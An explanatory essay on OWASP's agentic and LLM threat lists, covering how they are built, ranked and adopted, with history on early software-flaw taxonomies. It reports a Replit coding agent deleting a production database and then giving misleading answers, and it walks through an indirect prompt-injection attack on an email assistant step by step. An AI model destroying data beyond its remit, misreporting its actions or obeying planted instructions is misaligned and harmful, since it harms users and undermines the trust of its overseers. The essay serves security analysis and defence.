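# Whether named threat lists help or fragment security thinking about AI agents

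## What are the named threat lists for AI agents?

A threat list is a published set of named categories of attack or failure, often ranked and numbered, that security staff use to plan and check their work. Since 2023, several groups have published such lists for software built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind products like ChatGPT. The best-known list for AI agents is the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (the "Agentic Top 10"), which came out in December 2025. Its categories run from "agent goal hijack" to "rogue agents". People disagree about whether lists like this help those who secure agents to think clearly, or whether they split one problem into pieces that different teams handle separately.

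The answer affects how a company spends its money. Suppose a bank must secure an agent before launch and assigns each of the ten categories to a different engineer. This plan is sensible if the categories have different causes, and skipping one would leave that threat unaddressed. But if most of them share a cause, the bank is paying for several partial defences against one problem, and it may never make the design change that would have addressed most of them together.

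### An assistant that reads and sends email

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often with a user's or company's credentials. In an email assistant, for example, the tools are functions that the surrounding software lets the model call to read and send messages. The credential is a token that proves to the mail server that the assistant may act for the user. The server checks only the token, not whether the user wanted a particular message sent.

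John Sotiropoulos, who co-led the work on the Agentic Top 10, describes an attack on such an assistant step by step in his slides (Sotiropoulos 2026, *Agentic Security*). An outsider sends an email with a hidden instruction to reply with the full conversation and the earlier attachments. Nothing happens until the owner asks the assistant to summarise the thread. The software then loads the whole thread, including the hidden instruction, into the model's context, the text the model uses to work out what to do next. Instead of just summarising the thread, the model compiles the reply and sends it. The owner has not clicked on anything, and the assistant has used only permissions it actually had.

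Prompt injection is text that reaches a model and changes its behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. This case is indirect prompt injection, because the text came from an email, not from the user. The same email could fool a chatbot that had no tools, but the damage would probably be limited to a bad summary. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* says that when an agent goes wrong, the failure can continue through a whole sequence of access and action. A system may be working as designed while it takes steps that no human would have approved, because someone gave it overly broad permissions.

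### Weakness, vulnerability, threat, risk, incident

The email attack is a variant of a real case called EchoLeak. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Control the Chain, Secure the System*, the company Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. Hidden prompts in emails could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, silently leak data from a company's document stores and chats. The case helps distinguish five words that security writers often confuse.

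A *weakness* is a type of mistake that can make systems insecure. Here it is the failure to separate text the model should read from commands it should follow. A *vulnerability* is one instance of a weakness in one product. EchoLeak is a vulnerability, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in CVE, the public catalogue of individual vulnerabilities. A companion catalogue, CWE, covers types of weakness. A *threat* is a possible attack or failure, such as an outsider trying to steal documents by emailing instructions to an assistant. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. An assistant with access to a folder of newsletters has the same weakness as one with access to a law firm's client files, but a much lower risk. An *incident* is an event in which something actually went wrong.

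The people who promote the lists do not always distinguish disclosed vulnerabilities from incidents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, includes EchoLeak among its incidents. Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak as a vulnerability, which does not by itself establish that any attacker had used it. The post's example for rogue agents is an actual incident, in which a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a production database. Both are good reasons to worry, but only the Replit case is direct evidence of harm in the field, which matters whenever someone cites "real incidents" to argue for a priority.

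### Taxonomies, catalogues and awareness lists

The documents in this field also differ in what readers can expect from them. A strict taxonomy has a stated rule for assigning each item to exactly one place. Two analysts who examine the same flaw should therefore file it under the same heading, which makes the counts under each heading meaningful. An open catalogue is meant to provide coverage and stable names. Its editors add entries as new attacks turn up, and one attack may well involve several entries. A ranked awareness list is meant to give readers a place to start, so its editors deliberately include only the few entries they think matter most.

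It is therefore a bit unfair to criticize an awareness list for being incomplete. Overlapping categories are a fair criticism only if someone uses the list as a taxonomy, for instance by counting incidents per category or budgeting for each category separately. Titles don't reliably show which kind of document a list is, since authors use "taxonomy" for documents of all sorts. The Agentic Top 10 is an awareness list. On its page for the document, OWASP (2025) describes it as covering the most critical risks and giving builders and defenders "a clear starting point".

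### The ten agentic categories

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is an online community, led by a nonprofit foundation, that produces free security guidance. Its original Top 10, on web applications, became a common baseline in company security programmes, and OWASP has since applied the format to other kinds of software. More than 100 contributors worked on the version for AI agents.

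The definitions below condense OWASP's own, as Microsoft and Sotiropoulos report them. The examples come from Sotiropoulos's slides, and some are invented scenarios.

| Number | Category | Definition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | An attacker redirects the agent's goals or plans through planted instructions or poisoned content. | The email attack described above. |
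| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses legitimate tools in a harmful way, because of ambiguous instructions, manipulated tool output or unsafe chaining of steps. | A crafted request leads an agent to treat valid records as "old" and delete them. |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | An attacker gains access by exploiting credentials or authority that an agent inherited or received from another. | A powerful access token leaks to a lesser agent, and an attacker gets that agent to delete a private code repository. |
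| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Third-party agents, tools, plugins or update channels bring compromised components into the system. | A tool for the code-hosting site GitHub returns output with malicious "next steps", and the agent carries them out. |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Code that the agent writes or runs does something its owner did not intend, up to taking over the machine. | A web page tells Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, to download and run a script, which breaks out of its isolated environment. |
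| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | An attacker corrupts stored information so that it biases the agent's later reasoning and actions. | Planted text enters the long-term memory of Google's Gemini and distorts its answers weeks later. |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Weak authentication or integrity checks let an attacker fake, intercept or alter messages between agents. | An attacker registers a fake agent under a copied description, and other agents send it privileged instructions. |
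| ASI08 | Cascading failures | A single fault spreads through agents, tools and workflows until it affects the whole system. | One defence agent raises a false alarm, and the agents downstream shut the network. |
| ASI09 | Human–agent trust exploitation | An attacker abuses people's trust in an agent to obtain unsafe approvals or sensitive information. | A finance worker approves a fraudulent payment because the agent reports that it meets policy. |
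| ASI10 | Rogue agents | An agent drifts from its purpose, or an attacker compromises it, and it behaves harmfully beyond its intended scope. | The Replit coding agent deletes a database and then gives misleading answers about it. |

Some of these categories also appear under draft names. The press release announcing the list (OWASP, 2025) mentions "Agent Behavior Hijacking", and one of Sotiropoulos's slides from a month later still uses "Memory & Context Injection" for ASI06.

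The ten entries also differ in kind. Goal hijack is an attack, while insecure inter-agent communication is a weakness, a lack of checks. Cascading failure describes how damage spreads, whatever started it, and "rogue" describes the state an agent has ended up in. This mixture is acceptable in a list meant to raise awareness, but it means a single event can easily fall under several entries.

### The LLM Top 10, and the line between the two lists

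OWASP's older list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, dates from 2023. OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists the ten names in rank order and notes that OWASP kept all ten categories from the 2025 edition but changed the rank of eight and renamed one.

| 2026 rank | Name | What it covers | 2025 rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input that makes the model behave in ways the developer did not intend | 1 |
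| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Leaks of personal, business or security data | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the application needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | Tampered or unsafe third-party models, data and add-ons | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Corrupted training data that biases a model or plants a hidden trigger | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Use that exhausts computing capacity or runs up costs | 10 |
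| 7 | Misinformation | False but credible output that people or programs rely on | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Leaks of instructions, tool descriptions and policies not intended for users (formerly "system prompt leakage") | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the searchable stores from which an application fetches documents for the model | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software using the model's output without checking it | 5 |

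An entry's number means little without its year. "LLM03" was supply chain in the 2025 edition and is excessive agency in the 2026 edition, so an old audit report and a new one can use the same label for unrelated problems.

Although the LLM list includes excessive agency, which is about agents, OWASP separates it from the agentic list by the role of the model. The LLM Top 10 covers models used as components inside an application, while the Agentic Top 10 covers models that act, with tools to call, memory that lasts between sessions, and effects on other systems. By that rule, a program that sorts incoming mail into folders and uses a model only to label the topic falls under the LLM list, and an assistant that reads mail and decides what to send falls under the agentic one.

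Sources disagree on whether it also stays under the LLM list. The software-security company Mend.io, in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, says readers are meant to move to the Agentic Top 10 once the model starts taking actions. Cyber Security News, in *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, tells them to use both lists side by side. Using both makes more sense, because a model with tools can still leak data or produce false statements, and the LLM list has entries for both of those. But the team with the email assistant then has twenty categories to work through, several of them closely related.

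### The other main lists

Three other documents often come up alongside OWASP's. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, is an open catalogue of what attackers do. Its 2026.07 version groups their techniques under 16 tactics, or attacker goals, such as initial access and exfiltration, and marks which techniques apply to agentic AI. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which tests the company's own systems by attacking them, first published its *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems* in 2025. It separates security failures from safety failures, and failures new to agents from those already known in other AI systems. The US standards agency NIST classifies attacks on predictive and generative AI in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, whose 2025 edition sorts them by criteria that include the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

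These documents classify threats in different ways, so they are not simply alternatives to each other. For example, EchoLeak could correctly count as a goal hijack in the Agentic Top 10, a prompt injection in the LLM Top 10 and a sequence of several techniques in ATLAS.

### Two charges and a defence

One criticism of the lists is that their categories relabel a single failure. *The intern moves at the speed of light*, a newsletter piece by theintegratedintelligence, makes a version of this criticism. It grants that the ten agentic risks differ in mechanism (the causal steps by which a failure happens) but argues that most of them begin with the same weakness: an agent cannot reliably tell data it should read from instructions it should obey. Two categories have distinct mechanisms if removing the cause of one would not prevent the other. Authenticating the messages between agents, for instance,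 would block the fake agent in the ASI07 example but not the hidden instruction in the email. So the criticism cannot be right about every pair of categories, though it is harder to say how many pairs it is right about.

The other charge is that the lists split attention, and there is at least a lot to read. An earlier OWASP document on agentic threats covers only what is specific to agents and refers readers to OWASP's LLM Top 10, AI Exchange, original Top 10 and API Top 10 for the rest. OWASP has mapped the 2026 LLM list to nine outside frameworks and taxonomies, by SC Media's count. In September 2026 it also announced a separate crosswalk, a table that connects its guidance to established security and compliance frameworks (OWASP, 2026). Keren Katz, co-lead of the Agentic Top 10, called the available information on agent attacks "overwhelming" when that list came out, but meant this as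 a reason for having a short list. Mend.io instead advises companies to sort their AI components by what each can do (call tools, keep state, write to other systems), not by which OWASP list it appears on. Mend.io sells tools for making such inventories, but the advice does not depend on that.

One argument against both charges is that the lists give people a shared language. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the agent-security company Zenity, used that phrase in OWASP's press release and expected a shared language to bring more collaboration across the industry. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) says it should help security staff and business managers understand each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, points out that securing agents is a job shared by the companies that build models, the companies that deploy them and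 the people who use them. These groups need a way to describe problems to one another.

Most of the praise comes from interested parties. Bargury sat on the list's expert review board, and Zenity's business is addressing the problem that the list describes. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), by the consultancy Thoughtworks, is a somewhat more detached report on ATLAS. It says that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise, though this is based on its staff's working experience rather than measurement. A firmer test would check whether two teams give the same failure the same name, and whether having the name changes what they then build.

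## How are the lists made, and who adopts them?

Volunteers write the OWASP lists, and until 2026 their judgment alone decided the order of the LLM Top 10. Steve Wilson, who founded that list in 2023, told the software-security company ReversingLabs that the risks on it were purely theoretical at the time. There were so few incidents to count that it made sense to start by asking people who worked in security.

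For the first major revision, Wilson's team surveyed application security specialists about emerging risks that might not yet show up in its data, Malware News reported. A survey can catch a new risk early, but it can also reflect whatever the respondents have been reading about, and it is hard to tell which from the answers. The revision came out in November 2024 as the 2025 edition, together with a sponsorship programme. By then OWASP counted more than 500 experts on the project and more than 110 supporting companies.

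### From a threats document to ten categories

The Agentic Top 10 grew out of a longer document, *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, which OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative published in February 2025. It was the first in a series that later included a guide to threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system), advice for developers, a report on governance and an overview of security products. The group then drew up a list of ten risks and published a draft for comment.

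Sotiropoulos and colleagues say in their launch post that thousands of comments came in. Sotiropoulos names NIST, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Financial Conduct Authority, Airbus, JPMorgan, Microsoft and the insurance broker Marsh among the organisations that took part in the consultation. An expert review board evaluated the work, and OWASP released the finished list on 10 December 2025.

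Neither the launch post nor the press release gives a rule for choosing the ten. They don't report a vote, a scoring method or a count of incidents per category. So they don't show whether goal hijack is ASI01 because most contributors ranked it first, because it had caused the most trouble, or because it is a natural place to start explaining the subject.

The launch post says that incidents shaped the entries and that the risks "are not theoretical", but it names a case for only six of the ten. It describes identity abuse, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and the exploitation of human trust only in general terms. At least one of the six cases, the takeover of Auto-GPT, was the work of a security firm rather than criminals.

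The evidence has improved since then. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), the 2025 edition of OWASP's report on the state of agent security catalogued plausible threats, while the 2026 edition has CVEs, vendor advisories and breach reports for nearly every category of agentic risk. In March 2026, for example, a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a package that dozens of agent frameworks use to reach language models, had nearly 47,000 downloads in the three hours it was available. That case makes the supply chain entry much harder to dismiss as speculation. Such cases are weaker evidence that the ten categories are the right ones, because people who look for cases under existing headings will tend to find them.

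### Who writes the lists and who pays

Most of the people in charge work for companies that sell security products or advice. When the Agentic Top 10 came out, Keren Katz worked at Tenable, a security vendor, and Sotiropoulos at Kainos, an IT services company (OWASP, 2025). Wilson is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, which sells software for detecting attacks. Kyriakos "Rock" Lambros, who co-leads the LLM Top 10 and is on the core team of the agentic initiative, founded and runs the security firm RockCyber.

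The review board for the agentic list is more mixed. Of the eleven members on Sotiropoulos's slides, one works at NIST and two at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Six work for Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Cisco or Zenity, all of which sell AI services or ways to secure them. OWASP also says in its press release that the board includes representatives of the European Commission, but the closest match on the slides is a member who advises the EU.

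Companies also pay to support the project. In September 2026 OWASP announced F5 and WitnessAI as new gold sponsors and Evoke Security and Mondoo as new silver sponsors. The same announcement promoted an expanded directory of AI security products, so someone who learns about a risk from an OWASP list can use an OWASP directory to find a company that sells a remedy.

These interests are on the record, but nothing in OWASP's announcements supports the suspicion that a sponsor or an employer changed an entry or its rank. The suspicion isn't absurd, since OWASP had a public dispute about its web list in 2017. But the advice in the 2026 LLM list doesn't look much like a sales pitch for the whole industry. ReversingLabs reports that the leaders' main recommendation is to stop trying to build a model that nobody can manipulate, and to make sure that nothing critical breaks when someone does. That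 advice is unwelcome to companies whose products are supposed to catch every malicious prompt, although it suits those that sell identity and permission systems.

A subtler bias seems more likely. People who work on attacks every day will tend to think of AI risk as a matter of attacks, and this can affect their votes even when they act in good faith. The 2026 ranking gives some idea of how large the effect might be.

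### How OWASP ranked the 2026 LLM list

For the 2026 edition, OWASP checked the practitioners' vote against a record of incidents for the first time. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) gives the fullest account of the method. Lambros and Wilson ran the analysis while OWASP was preparing the list, and describe it as exploratory work by two members of the working group, not an official document.

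About 29 practitioners scored the importance of 20 candidate risks: the ten categories of the 2025 list, six new ones, and four narrower risks that the group had merged into broader entries. Their scores, which carry three-quarters of the weight, gave each candidate a median rank. OWASP says that hundreds of experts contributed to the edition, but many of them may have written or reviewed text without scoring the risks.

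To collect incidents, the team searched three public databases of software vulnerabilities (CVE, GitHub's security advisories, and OSV, which covers open-source software) for AI-related keywords. It added cases from AIAAIC, a database of AI harms and controversies that draws on news reports, for a total of 7,714 records. Three language models read each record and either assigned it to one of the 20 candidates or marked it as out of scope. Of the 6,639 records that had a usable label, 6,297 came from the vulnerability databases and only 342 from AIAAIC.

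Articles about the list often cite 6,639 records, but that figure overstates the evidence. The models marked 2,394 of them as out of scope, such as those about facial recognition or a biased hiring tool, which leaves about 4,200 relevant to the candidates. Later in the paper, Lambros and Wilson write that the classifier behind the 2026 figures never uses the out-of-scope label and puts every record into some category, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier description. The difference matters because about 38% of the records in a sample checked by hand belonged outside the list.

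Those manual checks also showed that 93% of the records the models filed under prompt injection belonged there, compared with 13% for vector and embedding weaknesses. Raw counts would be misleading, so Lambros and Wilson corrected them with a statistical model. As an invented example, suppose the classifier files 100 records under a category and 40 of them belong there. If those 40 are only half of all the cases that belong there, the corrected estimate is 80. The real model also treats both error rates as uncertain, so it gives each entry a range of plausible ranks.

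A median rank and an incident rate are in different units, and the last step puts them on a common scale. Each becomes a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which an entry lies above or below the average candidate. The blended score is then:

blended score = 0.75 × vote z-score + 0.25 × incident z-score

This strongly favours the vote. For example, with invented scores from 0 to 10, an entry that gets 10 from the voters and 0 on incidents ends up with 7.5. An entry that gets 7 on both ends up with 7 and ranks below it. Incident scores can reverse the voters' order only if two entries differ by more than three times as much on incidents as they do in the vote.

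According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders chose these weights because the list is a consensus product and one noisy year of data shouldn't override it. That caution is reasonable given the state of the data, but the exact split is still a judgment call, and it gives a small group a lot of influence. Ten of the 29 voters count for roughly as much as the whole incident record, though the method uses a median, so votes don't simply add up.

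Lambros and Wilson placed three of the ten published entries by the vote alone, without the incident data, because they could not estimate how many cases the classifier misses. These entries are data and model poisoning, vector and embedding weaknesses, and unbounded consumption. The new incident data therefore doesn't explain why unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth, one of the biggest moves on the list.

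### Where the vote and the incidents disagree

The two rankings barely agree. Lambros and Wilson measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce. They got 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with no real agreement and also with a moderate amount. These are the five candidates on which the rankings differ most:

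| Candidate | Rank in the vote | Rank by incidents (90% range) | Rough blend of the ranks | Place on the 2026 list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 (4–18) | 3.75 | 1 |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 | 16 (6–20) | 7 | Not listed |
| MCP tool interface exploitation | 7 | 16 (6–20) | 9.25 | Not listed |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 (1–5) | 10.25 | 7 |
| Weaponised LLM abuse | 17 | 8 (3–15) | 14.75 | Not listed |

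The fourth column adds three-quarters of the vote rank to a quarter of the incident rank, so lower is better. This score is cruder than the real method, but on it, persistent memory poisoning and exploitation of MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools) both do better than misinformation, and only misinformation is on the list.

The working group had decided to keep the six new candidates off the published ten, so the formula only ranked the ten existing categories. Every category from 2025 therefore survived, including Misinformation, which came thirteenth in the vote. Leaving out memory poisoning may be reasonable, since it has its own entry in the Agentic Top 10. But the LLM list does not show the ten risks that ranked highest when OWASP combined the vote with the incidents.

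Prompt injection would not necessarily have missed the top ten on incidents alone. It came twelfth of the 20 candidates, but its plausible range runs from fourth to eighteenth. Its first place on the final list isn't secure either. If the ranks are blended, as in the table, an entry that came second in the vote and third on incidents would score 2.25 and beat it. Sensitive information disclosure is near the top of both rankings and comes first when Lambros and Wilson use ranks. Prompt injection comes first when they use z-scores, so they report the two as joint leaders.

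They found no reliable order among the last four entries on the list: misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling. OWASP still numbered them seven to ten, so a company that moves money from one to another because of their ranks is reacting to noise.

Invicti, which sells application-security software, argues in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that the result for misinformation should make security teams uncomfortable, because it happens more often than they think. A confident wrong answer can certainly do more damage once an agent acts on it. But the evidence for the high incident rank is poor:

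- It depends heavily on the 342 records from AIAAIC, and nobody checked how often the labels on those records were right.
- For 16 of the 20 candidates, nobody measured how many of the relevant AIAAIC cases the classifier finds either. The statistical model starts by assuming about 1%, and at that rate each case found would stand for about a hundred.
- The category overlaps with others. A political deepfake is misinformation, but it is also weaponised abuse, and it may count as an attack through images or video, which was another candidate.

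Lambros and Wilson acknowledge all of this, and say that misinformation is the entry most likely to move once the measurements improve.

Lambros and Wilson also ran their classification on 46 agent incidents that the agentic initiative had collected and labelled, and it reproduced 26% of the original labels. They count this as modest corroboration, but it looks more like a warning that the lists may not give people a shared vocabulary. Two analysts who chose the same label only a quarter of the time would hardly seem to have one. The test is limited because the sample is small, one of the labellers was software, and the categories came from the LLM list, not the agentic one.

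### Does good defence explain the missing injections?

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injections to a "defense effect". Its 2026 document, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, says that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. The argument has some force, since defenses may keep incidents low and still be needed.

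The argument fits any result too easily. A low incident count for prompt injection is taken as a sign of hidden danger, but a high count for misinformation is also taken as a sign of danger. It's unclear what count would have persuaded anyone that a risk was smaller than the voters thought. To be convincing, the explanation needs evidence about defences that doesn't come from the incident count itself. At least three other explanations could also account for the gap.

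In RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026), Lambros points out that people file an entry in the CVE vulnerability database when a specific version of a product has a specific flaw. Prompt injection usually has no version number and no patch, and the vendor often doesn't agree that anything is broken. EchoLeak did get a CVE number, but many similar attacks may never enter the database.

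The labels could also be responsible. Each record got only one label, but an attack like EchoLeak is both a prompt injection (the cause) and a disclosure of sensitive information (the result). If the classifier tends to label such cases by their result, it lowers the count for injection and raises the one for disclosure. Lambros and Wilson found similar confusion between prompt injection and hidden context exposure, which occur together in many real incidents.

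Or the voters may overestimate the risk. Lambros and Wilson mention the usual survey biases, including a tendency to stick to last year's list. Prompt injection was first on that list, so anyone who had read it knew which risk was expected to rank first.

Different observations would support each of these explanations:

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
| --- | --- |
| Good defences keep the count low | Company logs with many attempts and few successes, and more successes where defences are weak |
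| The databases miss injections | Many more injections in sources with other entry rules, such as breach reports |
| The labels hide injections | A higher count for injection after someone relabels the same records by cause |
| Voters overestimate the risk | Few attempts even on poorly defended systems, or little damage when attacks succeed |

The relabelling test would take little work. A reviewer has already checked 1,200 of the records by hand and could go through them again, noting only whether injected text started the problem.

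The limited evidence suggests that the count of prompt injections is low more because vulnerability databases miss them than because defences stop them. OWASP's 2026 report on agent security draws on vendor advisories and breach reports as well as CVEs, and according to Help Net Security's headline, prompt injection drives most of the failures in production. We would expect this if the databases miss many injections. The evidence is imperfect, since the report covers only agents and OWASP compiled it. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, a "defense effect" from good detection is unlikely to be the main reason for the low count.

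Limiting what a company's agents may do could still protect it, because an injection can then succeed without consequences worth reporting. One could test this by attacking the company's own systems and recording how often the model follows the planted text and how much it can then do.

The voters could still be right, because OWASP asked them how important each risk was, while the incident record measures how often something happened. A rare attack that empties a company's document store can deserve first place ahead of a common one that wastes an afternoon.

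Lambros and Wilson call the expert ranking "robust", but their tests don't establish that it is. They had four language models relabel a sample, and none of them beat the existing classifier. This tests the labels, but it can't show whether 29 people judged a risk correctly, and even a better classifier can't find injections that never entered the databases. The test also isn't very demanding, because three of the four models seem to be the same ones that originally labelled the incidents, and all four date from 2025 or earlier.

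### Citing, mapping and redesigning

OWASP says that its 2026 LLM list had more than 10,000 downloads in its first 48 hours, and that the project has more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn. It is less clear how those people use the lists. A company can cite a list, map its products or controls to the categories, or change how it builds an agent because of something on the list. The last has the most direct effect on security but is the hardest to see from outside.

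Security vendors mostly cite the lists and map their products to them. Akamai, for example, discusses the 2026 LLM list in an article that also promotes its firewall for AI. Several vendors used OWASP's press release for the Agentic Top 10 in the same way. The company HUMAN said it had been preparing the industry for these threats and named its product. Such mapping can help a buyer find a tool for a particular problem, but it doesn't show that the tool works or that the list changed what the vendor built.

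The large technology companies have gone a little further. The launch post for the Agentic Top 10 says that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services refer to OWASP's earlier threats document or build it into their products, and that an NVIDIA framework for agent safety draws heavily on the threat modelling guide. Microsoft has since published guidance on the ten categories. But the launch post's claims are about documents that came before the list, so they show that OWASP's agent work had readers, not that the ten categories are useful. Nobody outside the project had yet had time to use the final version.

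Researchers can use the categories as labels, as Lambros and Wilson did for the LLM list, or as targets for new defences. OWASP announced a programme with LASR, a British laboratory for AI security research, to turn research into controls that companies can deploy. This was still a plan at the time of the launch.

There is even less evidence of adoption by insurers. Marsh took part in the consultation, and in January 2026 Sotiropoulos listed AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents with links to the insurance industry, among the mappings still to come. An insurer that charged less for agents with controls against the ten risks would give companies a strong reason to care about them, but taking part in a consultation doesn't show that an insurer does this.

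Public agencies have mainly helped to write and review the agentic list, rather than telling companies to follow it. Apostol Vassilev of NIST sat on the review board and called the list "technically sound" in OWASP's press release, and the launch post quotes a warm message from a national cybersecurity agency that it doesn't name. OWASP's ideas can also reach official guidance through individuals. Sotiropoulos wrote the implementation guide for the British government's code of practice on AI cybersecurity, which now forms part of a European standard.

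The clearest change to a working system in OWASP's own account is at GoDaddy. According to the launch post, the company put into production OWASP's proposed Agent Naming Service, which lets agents find and identify one another. Such a service could help against the fake agents of ASI07. But GoDaddy adopted a design, not a threat category, which suggests that a concrete design is easier to adopt than a warning. As a seller of internet domain names, it also had an obvious commercial interest in naming systems.

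The Agentic Adoption Challenge may provide better evidence. OWASP launched it with the list, and it offers recognition and certification to organisations that put the list into practice. To show that the list made a difference, participants would have to record which permissions and checks their agents had at the start, and which of those they changed because of a particular entry.

Some of the best advice from the people behind the lists doesn't depend on the rankings. Lambros recommends that companies limit each agent's permissions to the task at hand and require authorisation for its actions, and notes in RockCyber that this work is useful whether prompt injection really ranks first or twelfth. Lambros would trust a company's data on its own exposure over any published ranking when deciding how to spend a security budget.

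## Why could early taxonomies not give each software flaw one place?

Like agent incidents, flaws in ordinary software are hard to label consistently. Researchers have struggled with this since the 1970s, when two American projects tried to classify the security flaws of operating systems, the software that shares a computer among its users and programs. The researchers hoped that most flaws belonged to a few types, so that someone could search a new system for each type in turn instead of relying on an expert to guess where to look.

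### Searching for flaws by type

The RISOS project (Research in Secured Operating Systems) at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory studied IBM's OS/MVT, the UNIVAC 1100 Series system and TENEX. The IBM and UNIVAC systems were the most common large ones in the US government, which had new duties to protect personal data under the Privacy Act of 1974. Abbott, Chin and colleagues (1976), in *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems*, sorted operating system flaws into seven classes:

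| RISOS class | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Incomplete parameter validation | The system checks the first command in a chain but not the rest. |
| Inconsistent parameter validation | One routine accepts a blank space in a user's name when it grants access to a file. The routines that change or delete entries reject blanks, so nobody can revoke the access. |
| Implicit sharing of privileged or confidential data | The system leaves other people's passwords in memory that a user's program can read. |
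| Asynchronous validation or inadequate serialization | A user changes a request after the system has checked it but before the system acts on it. |
| Inadequate identification, authorization or authentication | A user loads a program with the same name as a system program, and the system runs the fake one. |
| Violable prohibition or limit | A program is supposed to stay within its own area of memory, but it can reach beyond it. |
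| Exploitable logic error | A user presses the interrupt key after guessing a password, and the system fails to count the guess. |

These classes were part of a larger scheme by Abbott and colleagues, a sentence with blanks for the kind of user, the kind of flaw, the resource the user reaches, the method and the resulting harm. The scheme separates the cause of a break-in from its consequences, while the Agentic Top 10 mixes the two.

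Abbott and colleagues concluded that there were only 5 to 15 basic flaws, "depending on the way they are described", and that these recurred because systems had similar designs. This was encouraging for anyone who wanted to search for flaws by type, but if the number of types depends on how people describe them, two careful analysts could produce different lists.

A flaw in the TENEX operating system shows how hard it can be to say where a mistake lies. The system checked passwords one character at a time and stopped at the first wrong one. It also let users detect when a particular page, or block, of their memory was accessed. An attacker could position a guess so that the character being tested was the last on one page and the rest fell on the next. If the system accessed the next page, the character was right. With 64 possible characters, an eight-character password would take at most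 about 512 guesses instead of 281 trillion.

Abbott and colleagues classified this password leak as implicit sharing of confidential data. They pointed out that someone could have proved the password checker and the memory system each correct, because the leak came from the combination of the two. The programmers fixed it by making the checker read the whole password every time, but that doesn't mean the checker alone was at fault.

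The Protection Analysis project at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute aimed to break the search for flaws into methodical steps, so that the result would depend as little as possible on the skills and motivation of the people involved (Bisbey and Hollingworth, *Protection Analysis*, 1978).

The project recorded more than 100 errors from six operating systems, according to Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*. Its researchers started with ten categories and later regrouped them into four:

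- *Domain errors*: a boundary between users or programs leaks.
- *Validation errors*: a program fails to check what it receives.
- *Naming errors*: two names refer to the same thing, or a name still gives access to something that should be gone.
- *Serialization errors*: events overlap or happen in an order that the program didn't allow for.

The project's researchers thought they had a very successful way to find errors, but they couldn't automate it. Tsipenyuk, Chess and McGraw say in *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms* (2005) that the procedure for reducing defects to abstract patterns was not comprehensive. In that step, someone has to decide what a flaw is an example of, so it still needed the expert judgment the project had hoped to do without. The project never published its collection of errors, which no longer exists, so nobody can check how well the categories fitted.

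### How, when, where and which assumption

Landwehr and colleagues, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, asked three separate questions about each of 50 documented flaws: how it entered the system, when it entered, and where in the system it was. The answers can help organisations decide how to prevent flaws. If most flaws are accidental, for instance, more testing and code review should help, but if most are deliberate, hiring more trustworthy programmers may work better. Of the 50 flaws, 22 entered during requirements, specification or design, and 15 while programmers were writing the source code. Landwehr and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from these numbers because they had not sampled the cases at random.

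Asking separate questions about a flaw removes some of the ambiguity. The same flaw can be both "a design mistake" and "a mistake in the file system", because the first answers "when" and the second answers "where". But a single question can still have two answers. The computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run) that secretly adds a way past Unix's password check. Landwehr and colleagues classified it primarily as a Trojan horse (a program that does hidden harm while appearing useful) and secondarily as a trapdoor.

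They acknowledged that strict divisions were often not feasible, especially at the finer levels. For example, failures to check a user's identity could have counted as validation errors, but they had seen so many that they kept them in a separate class. In *A Software Flaw Taxonomy*, Weber, Karger and Paradkar (2005) credit an earlier researcher with the more basic objection that a virus isn't itself a flaw, and that the flaw is some defect elsewhere in the system. The "Rogue agents" entry in the Agentic Top 10 invites a similar objection.

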